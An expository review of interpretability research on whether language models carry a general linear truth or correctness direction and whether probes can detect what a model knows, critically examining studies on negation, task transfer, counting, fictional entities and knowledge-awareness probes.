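Truth probes often fail when the sentence form, the task or the wording changes. If a model represented truth along one direction, a probe that had found this direction should work wherever the model can distinguish true statements from false ones. Some researchers conclude that there is no common truth signal, and that each probe detects something tied to its own training task. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) write in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that language models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

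How far a failure supports this conclusion depends on why the probe failed. The probe may have learned something that happens to coincide with truth in its training data, in which case a better probe might succeed. The activations may contain no linear truth signal for the new material. Or the model may never have computed whether the new statement is true, in which case no probe could succeed.

### Probes that break on "not"

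The best-known failure, found by Levinstein and Herrmann, involves negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear probe for LLaMA 30b (33 billion parameters, 60 layers) and trained it on affirmative statements about six topics. It was fairly accurate on a seventh topic. They then tested it on negated statements from that topic, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. For a further test, they added the affirmative statements from the test topic and negated statements from one other topic to the training data.

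| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Scientific facts, negated, after extra training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies, affirmative | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Companies, negated | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies, negated, after extra training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Before the extra training, five of the six results on negated statements were below 50 percent. Even a probe trained on the affirmative versions of its test statements did little better than chance on the negations.

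Levinstein and Herrmann think that more negated examples would not solve the problem. Training a probe requires statements whose truth nobody disputes, and the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify and likely to appear in textbooks. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would have done just as well on the original data. Adding negated sentences rules out one alternative, but some of the others would remain possible with any dataset that people can label with confidence.

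CCS needs no truth labels, but it had a similar problem when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on the same model with pairs of statements and their negations. The training loss was close to zero, but the accuracy was only between 50 and 57 percent. It can't be lower than 50 because CCS leaves open which end of its direction is "true". At layer 56, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it was detecting the word "not", even though they had centred and rescaled the two groups separately to prevent this. These scores come from a probe with a hidden layer, which can use differences that centring doesn't remove, but the other versions they tried had similar results.

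Defenders of a common direction can reply that these failures come from a confounded probe. Bürger and colleagues attribute them to training on affirmative statements alone, which mixes the general truth direction with one that reverses under negation. The extra training in the table included negated sentences, but for the test on scientific facts there were only 550 of them, alongside more than 16,000 affirmative ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran a cleaner test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using Azaria and Mitchell's statements. They negated both the training and the test statements, and a non-linear probe did as well as it had on the originals. So at least in this newer model, the activations contain information about whether negated sentences are true, and the earlier failures were due to the probes.

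Poulis and colleagues found that the failure also depends on depth. The reversal they saw at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lasted from layer 4 to layer 10. By the middle layers, a probe trained only on affirmative statements about cities transferred well to negated ones. They also measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 percent and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. The two-dimensional picture of truth may therefore describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of the model.

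Poulis and colleagues' claim that probes on early layers mainly capture polarity is slightly misleading, because a probe trained only on affirmative sentences has had no chance to learn about "not". In early layers, it more likely detects whether the city and the country belong together. The model seems to combine that match with the negation a few layers later, roughly as someone who believes in a general truth direction would expect. Depth doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, though, since they probed the last few layers of their model. They also read the word before the full stop, which Marks and Tegmark found to be a worse position than the full stop itself, but Levinstein and Herrmann's own initial tests showed little difference between the two.

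### Different tasks, different directions

Experiments that change the whole task provide a better argument for several signals. Most of these experiments use a different label. The model answers questions, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the probe reads the activations at or after the answer. The probe therefore finds neither a truth direction in the strict sense, because the text is the model's own answer, nor a correctness direction, because the model has already answered.

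Orgad and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and common-sense puzzles. They let the models answer at any length and probed the words that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia, probing Mistral-7B-Instruct at the answer gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the end of the response.

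Next they trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence for a common signal than it might seem, because they counted a reversed ranking as a success, so that an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. They also compared the probes with a simpler method that uses no activations from inside the network. It takes the lowest raw output score, or logit, among the answer's tokens, assuming that an answer is less reliable if one of its tokens has a low score. On a new task, the probes rarely did better than this. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two that require recalling facts or two that require common sense. Orgad and colleagues couldn't explain some patterns, such as why transfer between trivia and arithmetic was much better in one direction than in the other.

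Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for the reason by comparing the probes' directions. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and they found similar results for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Of their seven datasets, three test general knowledge, and probes transferred between these, while biology questions and mathematics problems were isolated. The cosine similarity between two datasets' probe directions was below 0.5 for most pairs and highest, above 0.7, for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which both test general knowledge. They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These were as accurate as the ordinary probes, but for most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15 percent of the coordinates they used were the same.

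It might be that a general signal exists and that one dataset isn't enough to find it. Azizian and colleagues therefore trained a probe on six of the tasks and tested it on the seventh. It did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself, and a more elaborate probe, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better. They then tried to build the seventh direction out of the other six:

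θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

Here θ₁ to θ₆ are the probe directions for the other tasks, and the weights α are fitted with labels from the seventh task. Even with those labels, the combined probe fell short. This is probably the strongest result for the view that the signals are separate, because the experimenters could mix the six directions in any proportion.

Task dependence also makes the probes less useful in practice. When probes trained on several tasks judged answers from a new one, they accepted 34 percent of the wrong answers on average, and 69 percent or more in a fifth of cases. A stricter cut-off reduced the average to 9 percent, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52 percent to 24 percent.

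One of the defenders' replies is that the label covers different kinds of mistake. A wrong capital city and a wrong judgement about a film review are both mistakes, but there is no reason why a model should represent them as the same kind of thing. Someone could accept everything Orgad and colleagues found and still think plain factual statements share a truth direction. The groups of tasks between which probes do transfer fit this view quite well.

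Another reply is that directions described as "orthogonal" can still overlap considerably. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's activations, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 is a considerable overlap. Plain cosines can also mislead because they give equal weight to thousands of dimensions along which the activations hardly vary and which barely affect a probe's scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, plain cosine similarity explained 56 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that accounts for the data's variance explained 98 percent. In Azizian and colleagues' data, plain cosines explained only 35 percent.

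The overlap between sparse probes is even harder to interpret. If many coordinates contain the same information, a sparse probe needs only a few of them, and small differences in the data determine which ones it uses. Two sparse probes could therefore read the same signal from different coordinates.

Low cosines also appear without logistic regression, whose direction can tilt away from the one that separates the averages. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, instead averaged the differences between right and wrong answers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the pairwise cosines between the directions for science questions, biology questions and popular misconceptions were below 0.15. The directions in Gemma-2-2B overlapped somewhat more.

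The most general reply is that failed transfer doesn't show that a common direction is absent. Ying and colleagues point out that a probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mixture of general and specific signals, and fail elsewhere because of the specific ones. A single probe they trained on all their datasets together did well on each of them. Similarly, in Azizian and colleagues' data, a probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than seven separate probes.

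This reply is weaker than it looks, because one probe can work on several tasks that share no signal. Suppose right and wrong trivia answers differ only in the first coordinate of an activation, and right and wrong arithmetic answers differ only in the second. The direction (1, 1) then separates right from wrong on both tasks. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the separately trained directions worked about as well as training one probe on everything, which is what we would expect if each task had its own signal. A joint probe is better evidence of a common signal if it also works on a task that was not in its training data, and theirs did poorly on that test. It isn't obvious what the fair comparison is, though. A probe trained on the target task can use features specific to that task, so a joint probe could do worse than it and still have found a weaker, general signal.

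### Counting and arithmetic

Datasets such as trivia and mathematics problems differ in many ways, including topic, length and difficulty. Poulis and colleagues returned to true and false statements and varied mainly the number of steps needed to check them. All the factual statements draw on the same knowledge of where cities are.

| Kind of statement | Example or description |
|---|---|
| One city | "The city of Paris is in France." |
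| One city, negated | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| Two cities joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the five are in Germany |
| Counting over six cities | Exactly 2 of the six are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
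| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for the first four kinds of statement became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. The signal appeared in much later layers for single arithmetic operations. It also appeared in late layers for counting over five cities, and even a probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of only about 0.75.

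Counting over two cities was easy, perhaps because it requires no real counting. The statement that exactly two of two cities are in France is true if both are, so the model can treat it like a sentence with "and". When Poulis and colleagues tested lists of three and four cities, performance dropped at three and changed little with longer lists. The difficulty therefore seems to come from counting rather than sentence length. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, the three other models they tested, showed the same pattern.

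Transfer followed the same pattern. A probe trained on one-city statements worked on pairs joined by "and" but not on counting. Training on harder tasks didn't help much. The AUROC was about 0.6 for a probe trained on counting over two cities and tested on counting over five, and about 0.65 for one trained on two arithmetic operations and tested on three.

A confounded probe can't be the whole explanation, because probes struggled with the counting statements even after training on them. Most likely, the model has not computed the answer. It processes the statement once, can't write down a running total, and has a fixed number of layers in which to retrieve each city's country, compare it with the one named, add up the matches and check the sum. If it doesn't complete these steps, its activations can't show whether the statement is true, and the probe's failure isn't evidence about whether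 truth has one direction or many. Testing this explanation would require checking whether the model can judge the same statements correctly when prompted, a comparison Poulis and colleagues leave to future work. If a model reliably gave the right verdict while every linear probe failed, that would be strong evidence against the common-direction view.

Defenders reply that a truth direction can only represent truths that the model has computed. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. On this evidence, the direction represents truth only for statements that a model of this size can check by recalling a fact or two or doing a single sum.

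In all these tests the model only read the statement. Poulis and colleagues repeated them with "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. The new truth directions had low cosine similarity with the old ones, and for arithmetic the signal appeared in later layers. But probes trained on arithmetic, which had transferred poorly before, now worked almost perfectly on one-city statements, negated statements and pairs joined by "and". Counting remained as hard as before.

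A meaningless prefix of the same length, "Green table running bright", gave much the same results as no prefix, so the additional words alone don't explain the improvement. "Read the following sentence" changed the layers at which the signals appeared but didn't improve transfer in the same way. The question's effect also varied. In the Gemma models, it mainly improved transfer from counting statements to simpler factual ones.

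This result suggests that a model may have separate signals for arithmetic and geography when it is only reading, and a shared one when it has to give a verdict. A defender of a general truth direction would say that the shared direction was always there, and that researchers had to ask for a verdict to find it. A sceptic would say that the probe now reads the model's upcoming answer, since it takes its activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model would reply. The signal can't depend on one word, because prompts that called for "true" or "false" produced similar directions to prompts that called for "yes" or "no". But a representation of the verdict the model is about to give is not quite the same as a standing representation of truth.

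### Familiar facts in unfamiliar wording

Most transfer tests keep the probe fixed and change the data. Haller and colleagues observe that this tests the probe more than the model, so they trained and tested their probes on statements altered in the same way. The alterations were typos, stray punctuation, machine translation into French or Spanish, and the inverted word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*. If a probe trained on statements with typos still fails on them, unfamiliarity with typos can't explain the failure.

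They measured how unfamiliar the altered text was by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard for the model to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, statements with high perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that data.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements and got worse as perplexity rose. Linear and non-linear probes declined at nearly the same rate, with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46, so a small non-linear network could not recover the lost performance. Probes also got worse with perplexity on three other datasets and in other models, though the rate varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had the steepest decline (−1.53), while Gemma-3 4B hardly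 declined (−0.07). Translating the statements reduced performance more than their perplexity would predict.

A confounded probe is an unlikely explanation for these results, which suggest that the truth signal in the activations gets weaker. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and depends on how a fact is phrased. But the weakening doesn't show that there are several truth signals, because a single truth direction could also receive less input when the model has trouble parsing the sentence.

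The paper itself contains some evidence for this milder explanation. Haller and colleagues also asked the model whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. This method declined faster than either probe, with a slope of −0.64. The model's own answers were therefore getting worse too, as one would expect if it often failed to understand the altered statements. Haller and colleagues found that the decline was just as steep for questions the model normally answers correctly. However, the model had answered those questions in their original wording, so this doesn't show that it could still understand them after the changes. Some of the machine translations may also have slightly changed the statements' meaning.

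### Statements about cities that don't exist

All the probes so far have used two labels, true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that this is a mistake, because a model's knowledge may support neither a statement nor its negation. For example, a researcher can check a map and label the statement "Bissau is in Congo" as false. But a model that never learned where Bissau is has no basis for that label, so training a probe on it fits the probe to the researcher's knowledge rather than the model's.

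It is difficult to find out which facts a model never learned, so the researchers invented names. A model can't know whether "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is true or false, because neither place exists. The researchers wrote similar statements about imaginary medicines and words, added them to true and false statements about real ones, and tested 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

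Three of the methods they tested were two-way probes, including the difference-of-means probe and Bürger and colleagues' TTPD. To make the comparison fair, they let these probes abstain by using conformal prediction, which uses a set of labelled examples to decide which labels are compatible with a given score. If exactly one label was compatible, the probe assigned it, and otherwise the statement counted as "neither". The probes still often placed statements about imaginary things firmly among the true or false ones. Probes trained on all three classes did much better.

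Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the direction that separates true statements from everything else with the direction that separates false statements from everything else. They argue that if truth were a single axis, these directions would be exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1. They found that the directions were not exactly opposite, and were less opposed in the better of the two three-way probes. They conclude that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites inside the model.

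The two-way probes' mistakes are good evidence of a confounded measurement. A probe that has only ever seen real cities has no reason to give imaginary ones a score near zero. But the comparison of directions doesn't refute a single axis of truth. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents truth and the second represents whether the model recognises the names. True statements are at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1), and statements about imaginary places at (0, −1). Using differences of means, with the other two classes weighted equally:

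true against the rest: (1, 1) − (−0.5, 0) = (1.5, 1)

false against the rest: (−1, 1) − (0.5, 0) = (−1.5, 1)

The cosine between these directions is −1.25 / 3.25, or about −0.38. They are far from opposite, even though truth in this example lies along one axis by construction. Both directions contain the second coordinate because both have to exclude the imaginary places.

The steering results also offer defenders some support. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed activations along each probe's direction just before the word that makes a statement true or false, and measured how much more this affected the correct word than a random one. Their three-way probe had the largest effect, 0.44 on a standardised scale, followed by TTPD at 0.41 and the difference-of-means probe at 0.16. A direction trained only on true and false statements can thus influence the model's choice of word nearly as much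 as one trained with the third class.

If the models have a separate signal for whether they recognise a name, they could still have a common truth direction, because recognising a name is not another kind of truth. But a confident "true" from a two-way probe would then be no evidence that the model knows anything about the matter.

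## The view that models carry a signal of whether they will recall a fact

A truth probe is applied to a statement that already contains an answer. Other work examines the model earlier, after it has read a question, or only the name of a person or film, but before it has produced a word. Some researchers think the activations at that point already indicate whether the model will recall the right fact. A system could use such a signal to look up the answer, or decline to answer, before making anything up.

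### Training a model to predict its own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters to predict which questions they would answer correctly. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". Each model answered every trivia question 30 times, with random sampling turned on. If 20 of the answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The loss on that question, for a predicted probability p, is

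loss = −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 20/30, so the model learns to predict the share of its answers that will be right. That share doesn't always measure knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked numbers at random.

The table shows the AUROC of predictions from two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks in the table.

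| Test task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia helped on every other task, though often only slightly. The high score on arithmetic may simply reflect the length of the numbers, which makes it obvious that some sums are harder than others. The predicted probabilities were also poorly calibrated on new tasks, meaning they didn't match how often the model was right.

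The prediction depended on more than the question's difficulty. The 52-billion-parameter model predicted an 18 percent chance that it would correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. This rose to 78 percent when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, even though the training questions came without articles. But an outside observer could also see that the article contains the answer.

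To test whether P(IK) measures more than question difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions it got right and 0.408 on those model B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on the questions it got right and 0.409 on those model A got right. P(IK) therefore reflects something specific to each model, but the difference is only about six percentage points. In a further test, model B was the better starting point for training a predictor of B's successes (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models were equally good starting points for predicting A's.

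Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so their method is not a linear probe, and the training may have created the signal rather than uncovered an existing one. Later researchers kept the model's weights unchanged and looked for the signal in its activations.

### Estimating knowledge from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, didn't even ask a question. They gave a model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon, and took the activations at the last token of the name. Their probe, KEEN, averages the activations from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way up the model, after rescaling each coordinate to run from 0 to 1. It then computes

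predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

where z is the averaged vector and θ contains the learned weights. The target is the share of questions about Napoleon that the model answers correctly.

On names that were not in its training data, the probe's predicted accuracy correlated with actual accuracy at between 0.58 and 0.68 for six models, from GPT2-XL to Vicuna 13B, which means it accounted for a third to nearly half of the variation in accuracy between names. A probe trained on question answering also predicted how much of a biography written by the model would be correct.

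Fame is an obvious rival explanation, and it explains more than raw page views suggest. The number of views of a name's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with accuracy, but a few names get most of the views, and this skew lowers an ordinary correlation. When Gottesman and Geva used a logarithmic measure instead, the correlation between popularity and the accuracy of Vicuna 13B's biographies rose from 0.37 to 0.65, against 0.66 for the KEEN probe. KEEN kept a clearer lead in the other settings.

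Another of Gottesman and Geva's experiments separates what a model has stored from what it will say. They fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. Accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 on average and its KEEN score by 0.18, so the probe tracked a real change in knowledge. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their KEEN scores hardly moved. For 85 of these other subjects, average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24. When they took each subject's activations from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the fine-tuned model, skipping most of the later layers, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. The model still stored the facts, but its later layers were failing to produce them. KEEN had therefore detected the stored knowledge correctly but overestimated how accurately the model would answer.

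Gottesman and Geva also point out that a score for a name can't predict whether a model will recall a particular fact. KEEN may predict that a model will answer 55 percent of questions about Napoleon correctly, but not whether it can name his military academy.

### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for individual features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

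They then broke the activation at the last token of each name into features with sparse autoencoders, and gave each feature a score:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 90 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown ones has a separation of 0.85. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest separation across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The best features came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "unknown" feature was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song), while the top "known" feature was active on the real names.

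Steering with these features changed whether the model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost every time, and could also make it decline questions about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model had declined to say when a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown was born, but it invented an answer after the "known" direction was added. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

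They also found a way the "unknown" feature could affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in the later layers copy facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction at a known name reduced this attention, and adding the "known" direction at an unknown name increased it.

The pushes were about twice the length of the activation itself, so they may have put the model in a state that it never reaches on its own. For this reason, *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two features in Gemma 2 2B, separating the question of whether a feature can steer the model from whether the model itself uses it. Another of Ferrando and colleagues' experiments is better evidence of use. They changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction,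 and refusals fell sharply. Erasure has its own problems, as Jiang's examples showed, but it doesn't push the model into an unnatural state.

Steering with these features had less effect when Ferrando and colleagues asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name. The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed the balance between "Yes" and "No" only a little. A model may also recognise a name without being able to recall a given fact about it, so they looked for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, leaving out questions the model declined. In Gemma 2B IT, an older and smaller chat model, the best such feature had an AUROC of 0.732 just before the answer began. On ordinary text, this feature is active where something is undisclosed or under investigation.

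### Facts the model knows and facts it has forgotten

A model may recall who directed a film but not when it came out. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, therefore labelled single facts instead of names. They represent a fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and an attribute, such as (Inception, director, Christopher Nolan). The prompt contains the entity and the relation, as in "The director of the movie Inception is", and the probe uses the model's activation at "is".

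The dataset covers 3,669 players, films, cities and songs, with four relations for each type. For 1,865 of these entities, Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact but not all of them. A probe that only detected familiar names would give every fact about such an entity the same label, so it would get some of them wrong.

The labels come from the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and Tamoyan and colleagues don't check which answer it actually gives. The procedure has four steps:

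1. Split the correct attribute into tokens, and let the model generate the same number of tokens.
2. At each step, find where the correct token ranks among all the tokens in the vocabulary.
3. Count the correct tokens that rank in the top 500 and those that rank in the bottom 30 percent.
4. Label the fact "known" if the first count is higher and "forgotten" if the second is higher.

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bottom 30 percent begins at a rank of about 179,000. If "Christopher" ranks 3rd and "Nolan" ranks 1st, both are in the top 500, so the fact is "known". If they rank 190,000th and 200,000th, it is "forgotten". The fact gets no label if the counts are equal, which happens when one token ranks 40th and the other 190,000th, or when both rank around 50,000th.

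Tamoyan and colleagues trained linear probes on 70 percent of the labelled prompts and tested them on the rest. The baseline in this table appears to be the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

| Model | Test accuracy | Baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.820 | 0.509 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.829 | 0.564 | 0.903 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.551 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.842 |
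| Pythia 6.9B | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.857 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.846 |

Probes on the Pythia models, an older family, gained much less over the baseline than the probe on Gemma 2 2B. Tamoyan and colleagues observe that the gain grows with model size, from nothing at 70 million parameters to 12 points at 12 billion. But the AUROC is almost flat from 1.4 billion parameters upwards. The gain grew mostly because the larger models had fewer "forgotten" facts, which lowered the baseline. There is good evidence that the smallest model lacks the signal, but little evidence that the signal keeps getting stronger in larger models.

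They also followed Pythia 1.4B through its training. Probes on the untrained model did no better than the baseline. The signal then appeared early and soon levelled off. Test accuracy was highest in the upper layers. Even at the end of training, the signal adds only three points of accuracy in this model, so a more gradual change would be hard to detect.

Tamoyan and colleagues tested how changes to the prompt affect the signal in Gemma 2 2B. Putting the film's title in quotation marks lowered accuracy from 0.82 to about 0.80, and an irrelevant sentence about a cat and a thunderstorm lowered it to 0.79. Adding a question before the statement, or facts about other entities, lowered it to about 0.75. Accuracy fell most, to 0.65, when other facts about the *same* entity preceded the prompt, as in "The release year of the movie Inception is 2010."

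They suggest that the additional facts dilute the signal. But if the probe partly detects how familiar a name is, repeating the name could make every entity look familiar. The additional facts might also help the model recall the missing one, which would make some of the original labels out of date. Either way, the result is a problem for practical use, because conversations often contain several facts about the same entity.

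### What those labels measure

A top-500 cutoff is very generous, since a model that always picks its most likely token never outputs the other 499. For many relations, almost every plausible answer fits in the top 500. After "The nationality of the player Youri Djorkaeff is", most of the world's nationalities could rank that high, even if the model has learned nothing about Djorkaeff. Gemma also splits numbers into single digits, so once it has started on a year, all ten digits will probably be in the top 500. A fact can therefore be labeled "known" when the model has only learned what kind of answer to give.

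The "forgotten" label is strict by comparison. A model that cannot reliably name a film's director should still rank the right surname above tens of thousands of word fragments from other languages. Many facts should therefore fall between the two cutoffs and get no label.

Leaving out borderline facts usually makes a probe look better, because they are the hardest to classify. Suppose a third of the facts are clearly known, a third clearly unknown and a third borderline, and a probe is right on 95 percent of the clear cases and 55 percent of the borderline ones. Its accuracy is 95 percent without the borderline cases and about 82 percent with them. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, reported probe accuracies above 85 percent in most of their tests on Llama 2, Qwen and Ziya chat models. But they kept a question only if all five of the model's answers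 scored in the top 35 percent for consistency with the right answer and with each other, or all scored in the bottom 35 percent.

Tamoyan and colleagues seem to have left out almost no facts. Their 3,669 entities have four relations each, which makes 14,676 facts, and 14,648 of these have a label. Either hardly any correct answers fell in the wide gap between the cutoffs, which is hard to believe, or the labelling didn't work quite as described. It is also strange that Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 12B both have 3,602 known and 1,810 forgotten facts about films, since their numbers for players, cities and songs are very different.

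The type of entity also partly predicts the label. In Gemma 2 2B, two thirds of the film facts are "known" and more than two thirds of the player facts are "forgotten". Guessing the more common label for each type would be right 65 percent of the time, which makes 65 percent a fairer baseline than 51 percent for the probe's 82 percent. For Pythia 12B, the same strategy would score about 76 percent, compared with the probe's 79. Tamoyan and colleagues balanced the labels across relations and rejected prompt templates that revealed the answer, but a probe can still learn from patterns in the prompts.

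Another weakness is the division into training and test data. Tamoyan and colleagues don't mention keeping all the facts about an entity on the same side. If they split the facts at random, the other three facts about a test fact's entity would all be in the test set less than 3 percent of the time (0.3³). About half the entities have the same label for all their facts, so a probe that memorized "Inception is known" would often classify a new fact about Inception correctly. Gottesman and Geva avoided this problem by testing on new names. Training and test accuracy were close in Gemma 2 2B (0.833 and 0.820), but this doesn't rule out memorization if the same names appear in both sets.

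So the activations in Gemma 2 2B predict which of these labels a fact gets, but the 82 percent figure is hard to interpret as a measure of the model's knowledge of its own memory. A more direct test would use new entities, grade the model's actual answers, and include only entities for which it knows some facts but not others.

### A correctness direction from trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues graded the models' actual answers. They found each model's correctness direction by difference of means on trivia questions, then applied it to five other datasets without retraining. Three test factual recall, with questions about which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. The other two are a set of simple sums and GSM8K.

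In each cell of this table, the first number is the AUROC of the correctness direction, and the second is the AUROC of the input-only baseline, a logistic regression on question embeddings. The direction and the baseline were both trained on TriviaQA.

| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
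| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
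| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.60 |

The direction transfers well to questions about cities and birth years in all six models, and beats the text classifier each time. This is the best evidence so far for a general signal about factual recall, because these questions look quite unlike trivia and the probe was not trained on them. On medals, the direction's lead is small in most models, and the text classifier does better in Qwen. About 160 trivia questions are enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 work as well as the full 48,540.

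Diversity in the training questions seems to matter. Directions trained on the narrower datasets transferred only sometimes, and most were nearly orthogonal to one another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues accept that some probably capture dataset-specific cues. TriviaQA covers many subjects, so a cue that works for only one has less influence on the average.

On GSM8K, the trivia direction predicts success little better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetical correctness may have separate directions. But the same direction predicts success on sums like 604 minus 866 very well, so arithmetic itself isn't the obstacle. Unlike a trivia question, which depends mostly on retrieving one fact, a GSM8K problem takes several steps, and the model can go wrong at any of them. The prompt also asked for a boxed number straight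 away, with no written working, and the models got only 11 to 44 percent of the problems right.

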